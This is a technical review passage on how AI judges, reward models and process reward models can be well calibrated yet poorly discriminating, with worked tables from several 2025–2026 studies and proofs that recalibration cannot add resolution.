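*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) measured calibration error and resolution separately to learn which answers a company could use without human review. A small open model, Gemma-2-2B, answered 10,705 test questions, and an automatic grader marked 81 percent of the answers correct. About 98 percent of the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which a given passage contains the answer. The rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

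They then scored each answer in several ways. For stated confidence, the model gave a probability along with its answer. For the AI judge, they showed the same model the question and that single answer in a separate call, and asked for a short reason followed by the probability that the answer was correct. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the answer. They also tested the average probability of the answer's tokens, classifiers that read only the text, and Laya, a model built to output a probability for a yes-or-no question without generating text.

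| Score | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0% |
| AI judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
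| Probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Base rate for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0% |

The probe has more than twice the judge's resolution, and an AUC of 0.88 against the judge's 0.72. An auditor who looked only at ECE would still choose the judge, because its ECE is 0.07 and the probe's is 0.22. The Brier score doesn't show the probe's higher resolution either. The probe's Brier score is 0.16, the same as stating the base rate for every answer, because its calibration error almost exactly cancels its resolution.

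Alves and Vermeersch then recalibrated every score with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters to the labelled data. The probe's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and the judge's from 0.07 to 0.01. With so little calibration error left, the Brier scores depended almost entirely on resolution. The probe's Brier score went from one of the worst to the best, while the judge's improved only from 0.15 to 0.13. These Brier scores are computed without bins, so the judge's low resolution can't be explained by its scores falling into a few wide bins.

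The probe was poorly calibrated largely because of how Alves and Vermeersch trained it. Correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones by three to one in the training data, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each correct answer a third of the weight of an incorrect one. This divides the odds the probe learns by three. An answer with an 81 percent chance of being correct, or odds of about 4.3 to 1, would get odds of 1.4 to 1, a score of 0.59. Grading was also stricter on the training questions, which had only one accepted answer each. Neither the weighting nor the stricter grading does much harm to the order of the scores, which is why recalibration worked so well.

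The last column of the table shows the practical effect of resolution. It gives coverage, the share of answers that the company could accept without review if 95 percent of the accepted answers had to be correct. With the probe, the company could accept 62.1 percent of the answers, and 43 percent of those left for reviewers would be wrong, compared with 19 percent of all answers. With the judge, it could accept only 0.5 percent, about 50 of the 10,705 answers.

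The judge did so badly partly because it used only 13 different scores and gave one of them to most of the answers. A threshold can only fall between two scores, so it has to accept or reject that whole group. GPT-5 clustered its scores in a similar way in Landesberg's study. Alves and Vermeersch used the score the judge wrote. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, might have separated some of the ties.

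Resolution alone doesn't determine coverage. The judge and Laya have the same resolution, 0.029, but at a 90 percent accuracy target the company could accept 57.3 percent of answers with Laya and only 0.5 percent with the judge. The text classifier's resolution is close to the probe's, but its coverage at a 95 percent target is about a third as high. Coverage at a strict target depends on how few errors there are among the highest scores, while resolution is an average over all scores.

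The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from about 75,000 graded answers to questions like those in the test, while the judge saw none. The text classifiers were trained on the same labels but had no access to the model's activations. Their AUC was 0.80, halfway between the judge's 0.72 and the probe's 0.88, so roughly half of the probe's lead over the judge could come from training on labels, and the rest from information in the activations.

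Without retraining, the probe had an AUC of 0.83 on six other question-answering datasets, compared with 0.71 for the judge. Coverage fell more than AUC did. Even with a new threshold chosen on these answers, the company could accept only 20.7 percent of them at 95 percent accuracy, although no other method got above 0.4 percent. The model answered only 65 percent of these questions correctly, down from 81 percent, which makes any accuracy target harder to reach.

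It is uncertain how far these results apply to other judges. Alves and Vermeersch tested one model grading its own answers. It has two billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies normally use as judges. Nearly all the questions could be answered from a passage in the prompt. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, where the model had no passage, the judge's AUC was 0.66 and the probe's was 0.62, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, an AI consulting company that funded the study, and they have not released their code. The study shows that a judge can have a low ECE and be almost useless for deciding which answers to accept, but it doesn't show how common such judges are.

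### Models' confidence in their own answers

More evidence comes from studies in which models rate their own answers to questions. Although these studies don't test judging, the models face a similar problem because they have to estimate whether they are right. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues described earlier, stated confidence had low calibration error but also low resolution. Other results from that study suggest that even this resolution was partly a product of the study's method.

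Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set. This raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output from 0.09 to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the sets. A score calibrated on a hard set is low for every question in it, so some of the resolution came from the researchers knowing which set each question belonged to.

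The models' stated confidence also depended heavily on how they were asked for it. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, they gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. They were also given the choice to answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90 percent sure should therefore always answer, but the models passed on 27 percent of the questions where they had claimed that much confidence. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the decision to answer was −0.07. An audit of stated confidence applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model, and needs to be repeated when the prompt changes.

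*Beyond Confidence* tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that stated confidence had reasonable resolution but a large calibration error. This seems to contradict the pattern above, but the results probably differ partly because the scores were prepared differently. The study converted ratings from 1 to 10 into probabilities by standardizing them, whereas Ghosh and colleagues calibrated their scores before measuring calibration error. Its models were also more varied, and some were much larger.

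In *Beyond Confidence*, asking models how much effort each task had taken worked better than asking how confident they were. The researchers treated low effort as a prediction of success. Averaged over the models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution of the seven ratings. Ratings of how pleasant each task was also had a lower calibration error than confidence, but only because they stayed close to their average, and they predicted errors poorly. The study did not ask AI judges to rate their effort, so it's unclear whether doing so would expose their doubtful verdicts.

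### Verdicts close to chance

The best judges on JudgeBench are right about 75 percent of the time or more, so their verdicts are informative even if their confidence is not. On some other tasks, the verdicts carry very little information. *rTaste* (2026) cites several recent tests of research judgment. In one of them, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

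A judge that is right 60 percent of the time has an outcome resolution of 0.1² = 0.01 from its verdicts alone. At 77 percent, the resolution is 0.073, about seven times as much. The 60 percent is itself uncertain, because random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five points, and the best score among several models is usually partly luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's below-chance score is uncertain too. If the model reliably picked the worse proposal, reversing its verdicts would make them useful, but a small shortfall on so few pairs is weak evidence that it does.

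A research funder who relied on a judge that is right 60 percent of the time would often back the weaker proposal, even if the judge's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

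## What has been found about the probabilities of reward models

A reward model trained on comparisons gives a probability that people will prefer one response to another, whereas an AI judge has to be asked for its confidence. Developers fit the rewards so that this Bradley-Terry probability predicts people's choices, which gives more reason to expect calibration from it than from a judge's stated confidence. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether this probability and similar scores are calibrated. None of them reports calibration error and resolution as separate terms in its main text, although some of their figures put bounds on resolution.

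### What log-loss training achieves

Log-loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a reward model trained with it would end up with calibrated probabilities if it had unlimited comparisons and enough flexibility to match people's choices. Real models have a weaker property, which arises because a network can multiply all its rewards by a constant by scaling up its last layer.

For each training pair, let m be the gap between the two rewards, ignoring its sign. Let c be the sigmoid of m, the probability that the model gives to its own choice, and let z be 1 if the person made the same choice and 0 if not. Once training has found the best scale, a slight stretching or shrinking of all the gaps no longer changes the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

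average of m × (z − c) = 0

Average accuracy equals average confidence when both are weighted by the gap. If every gap were 1.2, c would be 0.77 for every pair, and the model would have to agree with people on 77 percent of the training pairs. When gaps vary, the model still cannot be overconfident at every gap, but overconfidence at large gaps can offset underconfidence at small ones. The equation does not guarantee any resolution. A model that gives every response the same reward also satisfies it, because all its gaps are zero.

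In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness were well calibrated on new comparisons. Models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident.

### How the calibration gets lost

The equation holds only for the training pairs. If a model learns to order every training pair correctly, z is always 1 and larger gaps always lower the loss, so training keeps widening them. Suppose such a model agrees with people on 77 percent of new pairs. It would be calibrated with gaps of 1.2, but if training triples the gaps to 3.6, its predicted probability will be 97 percent. Its accuracy stays the same, and dividing the rewards by three would restore calibration. Developers can also limit the widening by training briefly, and *RewardUQ*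 trained its models on each pair only once.

A reward model calibrated to one set of labels can also be miscalibrated on another. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that human raters often agree less than 77 percent of the time on the three preference tasks they study. If two raters err independently and equally often, 77 percent agreement means that each picks the better response about 87 percent of the time. A reward model that always ranked the better response higher and was calibrated to such raters would give that response a probability of about 0.87, and would look underconfident on a benchmark with verified answers.

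The opposite problem arises when a reward model relies on features that stop being useful. Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models tended to favour answers that expressed high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. Other superficial features have continued to mislead reward models. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of eight conventional reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard version tests whether features such as style and length mislead a model. All eight were less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, by 17 to 47 points.

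Accuracy fell the most for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from 88.9 percent on the easy pairs to 42.1 percent on the hard ones. Verdicts alone contribute (a − 0.5)² to resolution on the outcome event, where a is the accuracy. This is 0.151 on the easy pairs and 0.006 on the hard ones, where a user would have to reverse the verdicts to benefit. The model cannot be calibrated on both sets unless the gaps between its rewards shrink along with its accuracy.

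### When preferences depend on something hidden

People's preferences often depend on things missing from a reward model's input, such as what the person asking already knows. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 rank three responses A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 10 rank them C, B, A. Then 60 percent prefer A to B, 90 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer A to C.

No three rewards can match these frequencies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Odds of 1.5 and 9 therefore imply odds of 13.5, or a probability of 93 percent instead of 60. However many comparisons the model is trained on, its probability will be wrong for at least one of the pairs. But a model given each person's group could predict every choice.

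Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a related distortion in a setting where they knew the true probabilities, in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They tested a language world model, not a reward model. It takes a description of an action and gives a probability to each possible outcome. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it must not touch, with 12 possible outcomes. The result depends on friction, delay and a small position error, none of which is included in the model's input. For each situation, the researchers simulated 80 combinations of these factors to get the outcome frequencies, and first trained the model to match them closely.

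They then continued the training with comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation produced an outcome, and a fixed rule selected whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss used the model's probabilities for the two candidates as their strengths.

A simpler case shows how a model can be perfectly calibrated about which candidate wins a comparison and still be badly wrong about what will happen. Suppose a cube ends up at the left or right end of a table equally often, and never in the middle. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the cube lands on the right, because it is closer, so it wins half of those comparisons. By symmetry, every pair of candidates splits evenly. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same strength, which correctly predicts even odds in every comparison but also assigns a probability of one third to the cube landing in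 the middle.

In the experiment, the probability that the model gave to outcomes that never occurred in the simulations rose from 0.8 percent to 39 percent in one run and 43 percent in another. More comparisons did not help, because even the best possible Bradley-Terry fit puts 38 percent on such outcomes, as Shi and colleagues had calculated beforehand. When they trained on the same comparisons with a loss that took the judging rule into account, this probability stayed below 1 percent.

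Most of the damage was to calibration. The robot was supposed to act only if the predicted chance of an accident was at most 23 percent. With the inflated probabilities, it wrongly held back in about 13 percent of situations, up from 2 percent. Choosing a new threshold removed that loss, so the model still ranked situations by risk fairly well. But when choosing among several pushes in the same situation, it did about 5 percentage points worse in expected value than the model trained with the judging rule. The ranking across situations was damaged less than the choice within each one, which resembles the difference between pooled scores and scores for a single prompt.

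This result comes from one simulated task with one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models. The mechanism could still apply, because the best Bradley-Terry fit depends on the outcomes and the comparisons, not on the network. An auditor should treat the Bradley-Terry probability as a forecast of which response wins a comparison, not as the chance that a response is correct.

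### Putting different prompts on one scale

Preference data normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and adding the same number to both rewards does not change the loss. Training on these comparisons therefore does not require rewards for different prompts to be on the same scale.

Balashankar and colleagues used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then plotted the rewards against their ranks. If each reward equalled the share of responses with lower rewards, the points would lie on a diagonal line. For most prompts they were far from it, by distances that varied between prompts. The researchers call this miscalibration, but they compared the rewards with one another, not with human choices or correct answers. The plot therefore measures neither calibration error nor resolution as forecasters define them. It suggests, however, that the same reward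 can belong to an excellent response to one prompt and a mediocre response to another.

Their remedy replaces each reward with the share of the model's responses to that prompt that it beats. This share depends only on the order of the rewards, so random rewards would look just as well calibrated. The remedy also gives every prompt roughly the same average, which erases any information about which prompts are hard. That doesn't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt, but the judge in the earlier example, which distinguished only easy prompts from hard ones, would lose all its resolution.

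Another approach is to train reward models on absolute levels of quality. Peng and colleagues collected 186,000 responses from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. A language model graded each response by how the user reacted in the next message, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probability that a user's satisfaction exceeds each of three levels, and adds these probabilities to get a score.

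On pairs from RM-Bench, WildReward has a reported expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028, compared with 0.088 for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. Both figures were computed after Platt scaling, which was fitted on half of the pairs and tested on the other half. They therefore show how well an S-shaped curve relates the gap in scores to accuracy, not whether the original scores were calibrated. They don't measure resolution either. If the gaps were unrelated to accuracy, Platt scaling could give every pair the same probability, equal to the model's overall accuracy, and ECE would still be close to zero.

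Another result from the same study does measure resolution. WildReward was right on 87 percent of the pairs in the half with the largest gaps. If this was the larger version of the model, which was right on 78.4 percent of pairs overall, it was right on about 70 percent of the other half. Each half's accuracy then differs from the overall accuracy by 0.086, so the resolution for correctness is at least 0.086², or about 0.007, and dividing the halves further could only raise it. A reviewer who checked the half with the smaller gaps would find about 70 percent of the errors, compared with about 50 percent for a random half.

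Peng and colleagues also scored 948 new WildChat responses and measured how well the scores separated responses that pleased users from those that did not. WildReward had a much higher AUC than the conventional reward models. This is evidence of better discrimination across prompts, where models trained on comparisons start at a disadvantage. Part of the lead may exist because the test labels came from the same source and were produced by the same method as WildReward's training labels.

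*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Anyone who reads this as a probability of preference has to decide how to count ties, because if all nine ratings are equally likely for both responses, each beats the other only 44 percent of the time. In a second version, the researchers added labels of bad, normal and good, and trained the model to rate responses with those labels 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, respectively.

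They then measured how often the model chose the right one of these three groups for a response, and how well its confidence matched that accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.6% | 0.267 | 96.3% |
| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 0.106 | 91.7% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.9% | 0.052 | 96.1% |

The researchers credit the quality labels with preventing overconfidence, but accuracy and ECE add up to almost the same total for the baseline and the best model, as they did for most of the AI judges on JudgeBench. If both models were overconfident throughout, that total is their average confidence, about 96 percent, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose. The table also lists the baseline only as Qwen-2.5-32B and includes no Bradley-Terry reward model, so it does not show that ordinal training calibrates a model better than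 training on comparisons. Nor does it show whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Accuracy and confidence in one number

Some reward models also estimate how uncertain their own rewards are. This uncertainty comes from limited training data, and differs from disagreement among people. A model with enough data could be certain that a pair divides people evenly. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating it:

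- training 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model and measuring how much their rewards differ
- training eight versions of the language model itself, each with its own small set of adjustable weights
- running one model 20 times while randomly switching off some of its final activations
- fitting a single linear layer and calculating how uncertain its weights are

Each method puts an interval around the reward. The researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. To rank the methods, they count the right predictions (T) and the wrong ones (F), and how many of each were confident (CT and CF):

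ranking score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

They describe the ranking score as combining accuracy and calibration, but its formula does not include the predicted probabilities. They used ECE only beforehand, to exclude settings where it exceeded 0.05. The score combines accuracy with how well the intervals separate right predictions from wrong ones, and two models can get similar scores despite large differences in both. Two invented models, each tested on 100 pairs, show this.

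| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 80 | 70 |
| Confident and right | 80 | 39 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Ranking score | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Resolution, correctness event | 0 | 0.027 |
| Resolution, outcome event | 0.090 | 0.067 |

Model X is right more often, but it is confident about every pair, so its intervals do not help find its errors. Model Y makes 30 errors, more than X, but 25 of them are among the 56 pairs it marks as uncertain. A developer choosing between single responses would prefer X, while one who could send uncertain pairs to people might prefer Y.

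No method had the best score in every setting. Model size and starting point mattered most. Models did better when they started from reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than from general-purpose language models. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

These results come from RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* excludes that benchmark from one of its averages because of known data contamination (test material appearing in training data). Such overlap may account for some of the benefit of the better starting point.

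ECE was typically below 0.1 for all four methods. This is weak evidence of quality because the smaller models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, where even a useless model gets a low ECE. The study's calibration measure for intervals has a similar weakness. It penalises a bound only when the observed frequency lies beyond it, so a model that gave the range 0 to 1 for every pair would get a perfect result.

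### Process reward models and the chance of success

People often read the score of a process reward model as the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. That chance depends on which language model continues the reasoning. A strong model may still reach the correct answer after a poor start when a weak one would not, but the process reward model's input includes only the question and the steps so far.

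*Know What You Don't Know* measured how much this matters for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open process reward model at the time. Six language models worked on 500 problems from the MATH dataset and 60 harder ones from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers estimated the chance of success after each step by having the language model that wrote the step continue from there eight times and counting the correct answers. The table shows the process reward model's ECE before and after the researchers retrained it.

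| Language model | MATH problems solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME problems solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14% | 0.508 | 0.069 |
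| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |

The process reward model's original scores were too high, especially on harder problems. On MATH, the error was largest for the weakest language models, as one would expect if the reward model does not account for which language model completes the solution. On AIME, the pattern reversed, and the weakest model had the lowest ECE.

The AIME scores still carried some information, because the better model's solutions got higher scores on average. But both models' averages were far above their real chance of success. Nearly all the error came from overestimates, so the average score must have been close to the success rate plus the ECE. That puts the average at about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 0.4 percent of the problems, and about 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved 14 percent.

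The researchers first fitted three standard recalibration methods on MATH problems, and all three did poorly on AIME. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, which can move a score towards 0.5 but never past it. It can lower a score of 0.9 to 0.51, but not to 0.14. Isotonic regression does not have this limit, and neither does histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. But all three methods use only the score, and the same score meant a lower chance of success on the harder AIME problems.

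They therefore retrained part of the process reward model for each language model, so that its output could also depend on the question and the steps. The new version uses quantile regression to estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the chance of success. For the 10th percentile, the training penalty is 0.9 times the error if the estimate is too high and 0.1 times the error if it is too low. The true chance exceeds the estimate that minimizes the average penalty nine times in ten, so that estimate is a cautious lower bound.

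This worked better than recalibration, but an ECE of 0.09 to 0.15 remained on MATH. One reason may be that the researchers tested the 50th percentile, whereas a calibrated score has to match the mean. If 40 percent of similar partial solutions are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail, the 50th percentile of their success probabilities is 0, but the mean is 0.4.

ECE does not show whether the retrained scores had better resolution. The study also reports a "Brier score", but it compares the scores with the estimated chances of success instead of with individual outcomes. Let r be the score, p the true chance of success, and f the average chance among partial solutions with that score. Then

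average of (r − p)² = average of (r − f)² + average of (p − f)²

The first term on the right is calibration error. The second is the loss from giving the same score to partial solutions with different chances of success, and it shrinks as resolution improves. A lower total can therefore come from better calibration, better resolution or both. Using only eight continuations adds at most 0.03 of noise.

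On AIME, retraining lowered this total from 0.19–0.41 to 0.003–0.08. Much of that improvement required no ability to tell good partial solutions from bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.7 percent of the problems. If its partial solutions succeeded about as often, a constant score of 0.027 would have an error of at most 0.027 × 0.973 = 0.026, lower than the retrained score's 0.041. For Llama-3.2-1B, a constant score of zero would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the retrained score. The retraining was still useful, because the researchers could not have chosen these constants without knowing the success rates on AIME. But the figures do not support their conclusion that the new scores are better at distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

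Calibrated estimates help a system decide how many times to attempt a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a 99 percent chance of at least one success, a system needs 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. Using the original scores for the question alone, the system averaged 1.04 attempts per MATH problem for all six language models, although their success rates ranged from 23 to 80 percent. After retraining, it averaged about 41 attempts for Llama-3.2-1B and 15 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and its accuracy was within two points of that from 64 attempts.

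The researchers also tested the process reward model ReasonEval-7B, whose original scores were fairly well calibrated, unlike those of the Qwen model. They used both models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each MATH problem.

| Language model | Single attempt | Best of 64, chosen by Qwen | Best of 64, chosen by ReasonEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
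| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 75.0% |

The badly calibrated Qwen model chose better solutions than ReasonEval for all six language models. For three of them, ReasonEval's choices were worse than a single attempt, by as much as 14 points. Best-of-64 selection depends only on which solution gets the highest score, so ReasonEval may rank ordinary solutions better than these results suggest.

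## Why recalibration cannot restore discarded evidence

Recalibrating ReasonEval's scores with any strictly increasing function would not have improved its choice of solutions, because the highest-scored solution would have stayed the highest. No recalibration function, increasing or not, can separate two responses with the same score, because the score is its only input. If a judge gives 0.8 to both a sound proof and a bluff, their scores will still be equal after recalibration.

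### The claim and its proof

Let s be the judge's score for a response, and let f(s) be the fraction of responses with that score that are correct, in the population where people will use the judge. A recalibrator turns s into a new score t by any rule, even a random one, as long as the randomness is independent of the response. No such t has a lower expected Brier score than f(s).

The proof reuses a step from the proof of Murphy's decomposition. If every response with score s gets the same forecast c, and y is the outcome, then within that group

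mean of (c − y)² = (c − f(s))² + f(s)(1 − f(s))

A recalibrator without dice gives the whole group one value, so c is t. With dice, t varies within the group, but responses that get one value of t are correct as often as those that get another, so the equation holds for each value separately. Averaging over all responses gives

Brier score of t = mean of (t − f(s))² + mean of f(s)(1 − f(s))

The last term is the same for every recalibrator. The other term is never negative and is zero only if t always equals f(s), which completes the proof. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the corresponding result for every proper scoring rule, with the rule's own divergence in place of the squared difference.

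The last term equals UNC − RES (uncertainty minus the resolution of the original score) by Murphy's decomposition. Recalibration can therefore remove calibration error, but it can't lower the Brier score below this value.

Resolution itself can't rise either. A group of responses with the same new score t may come from several old scores, so its frequency is an average of their frequencies. The variance of f(s) splits into a part between these groups and a part within them:

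RES(s) = RES(t) + mean variance of f(s) among responses with the same t

Recalibration therefore cannot increase a score's resolution. It leaves resolution unchanged if it merges only scores with equal outcome frequencies, so a strictly increasing function, which merges no scores, preserves it. Adding random noise to break ties makes the scores look more varied, but a system that uses the noise to choose among tied responses is still choosing at random.

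### The log-loss version

Under log-loss, resolution is the mutual information between score and outcome. Processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything else, a result known as the data processing inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) uses the running example of a card drawn from an endless deck. The card's suit has two bits of uncertainty, and learning its colour removes one. If someone knows only that the card is red, hearts and diamonds remain equally likely however they describe that fact.

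Write I(y; s) for the information that s carries about the outcome y, and I(y; t | s) for what t adds once s is known. The information in the pair (s, t) is the same whichever of the two comes first, so

I(y; s) + I(y; t | s) = I(y; t) + I(y; s | t)

The recalibrator computes the new score t from the original score s and independent randomness, so t adds no information about the outcome y once s is known, and I(y; t | s) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(y; s) = I(y; t) + I(y; s | t). Since I(y; s | t) cannot be negative, I(y; t) is at most I(y; s). The lowest expected log-loss that any function of a score can reach is the entropy of y minus the information the score carries about y, so recalibration cannot lower this minimum.

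In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied a broader version of this question, using a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, one experiment is more informative than another if it allows any level of risk that the other allows, however mistakes are penalized. By Blackwell's theorem, set out in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this is true exactly when the less informative experiment is a garbling, or noisy version, of the other. A score is at least as informative as any garbling of it, because anyone who has the original can produce the garbled score and act on that instead. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse with a geometric argument. For events with two outcomes, such as correct and incorrect, Blackwell showed in *Equivalent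 Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) that the comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error. A recalibrated score is a garbling of the original, so it cannot help anyone who already knows how often responses are correct at each original score. It helps people who would otherwise take the original scores at face value.

### A judge that reads only fluency

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers using only their fluency, and half of them are fluent. The reasoning is sound in 60 percent of the fluent answers and 40 percent of the others. Answers with sound reasoning are correct 90 percent of the time, and answers with unsound reasoning 10 percent of the time, whether or not they are fluent.

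| Type of answer | Answers | Correct | Fluency judge after recalibration | Judge that sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, sound | 300 | 270 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Fluent, unsound | 200 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Not fluent, sound | 200 | 180 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Not fluent, unsound | 300 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

Of the 500 fluent answers, 290 are correct, so a perfect recalibrator gives each of them 0.58 and each of the others 0.42. Both values are 0.08 from the base rate of 0.50, so resolution is 0.08² = 0.0064 and the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.0064 = 0.2436. This is barely better than giving every answer 0.50. A calibrated judge that sees the reasoning has a resolution of 0.4² = 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.09. The fluency score provides 0.019 bits of information about correctness, compared with 0.531 bits from the reasoning.

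Both judges are perfectly calibrated, and the gap of 0.1536 between their Brier scores is grouping loss. It arises because the fluency judge gives the same score to answers with a 90 percent chance of being correct and answers with a 10 percent chance.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, prove a general formula. Let q be the probability that a response is correct given everything in the judge's input. Then

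Brier = mean of (s − f(s))² + mean of (f(s) − q)² + mean of q(1 − q)

The terms are calibration error, grouping loss and irreducible loss. The proof applies the earlier step twice. Applying it first to groups with the same score splits the Brier score into the calibration error and the mean of f(s)(1 − f(s)). Each group then divides into subgroups with the same q. Applying the step to these subgroups, with f(s) as the forecast, splits that mean into the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. For fluent answers, the grouping loss is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.58)² = 0.1536, and by symmetry it is the same for the other answers.

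Kull and Flach illustrate the formula with eight cases that have two features. Only the second feature affects the outcome, but their model uses only the first. On the scale used here, its Brier score of 0.250 consists of 0.031 for calibration error, 0.031 for grouping loss and 0.188 for irreducible loss. Another model uses the same feature but predicts 0.4 where theirs predicts 0.3, and it scores 0.235. Perfect recalibration would bring both models to 0.219, and a model would have to use the second feature to score lower than that.

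Grouping loss is the resolution available from the input that a score lacks. It equals the average variance of q among responses with the same score, so resolution and grouping loss add up to the total variance of q. In the fluency example, resolution is 0.0064 and grouping loss is 0.1536, for a total of 0.16, so the judge's score keeps 4 percent of the available resolution.

Tasche explains in *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) that grouping loss is zero exactly when the score is sufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing once the score is known. A score is sufficient if it ranks all responses as their true probabilities do, with ties in the same places. Tasche considers this a demanding condition, although Zadrozny and Elkan wrote in 2002 that most supervised learning methods produce scores that rank cases correctly. Higher scores may well go with higher observed frequencies,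 as they do for the fluency judge, but they are much less likely to match the ranking by q, which depends on everything in the input.

Good accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe a calibrated classifier whose cases scored 0.7 fall into two regions, one with a true probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.8. If these are the probabilities that a response is correct, "correct" is the best verdict in both regions because both probabilities are above 0.5. But a company that accepts only responses with at least a 75 percent chance of being correct would want to accept the second region and reject the first, and the score of 0.7 doesn't distinguish them. Tasche proves that if a score has any grouping loss, the full input would allow better decisions for some relative weighting of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

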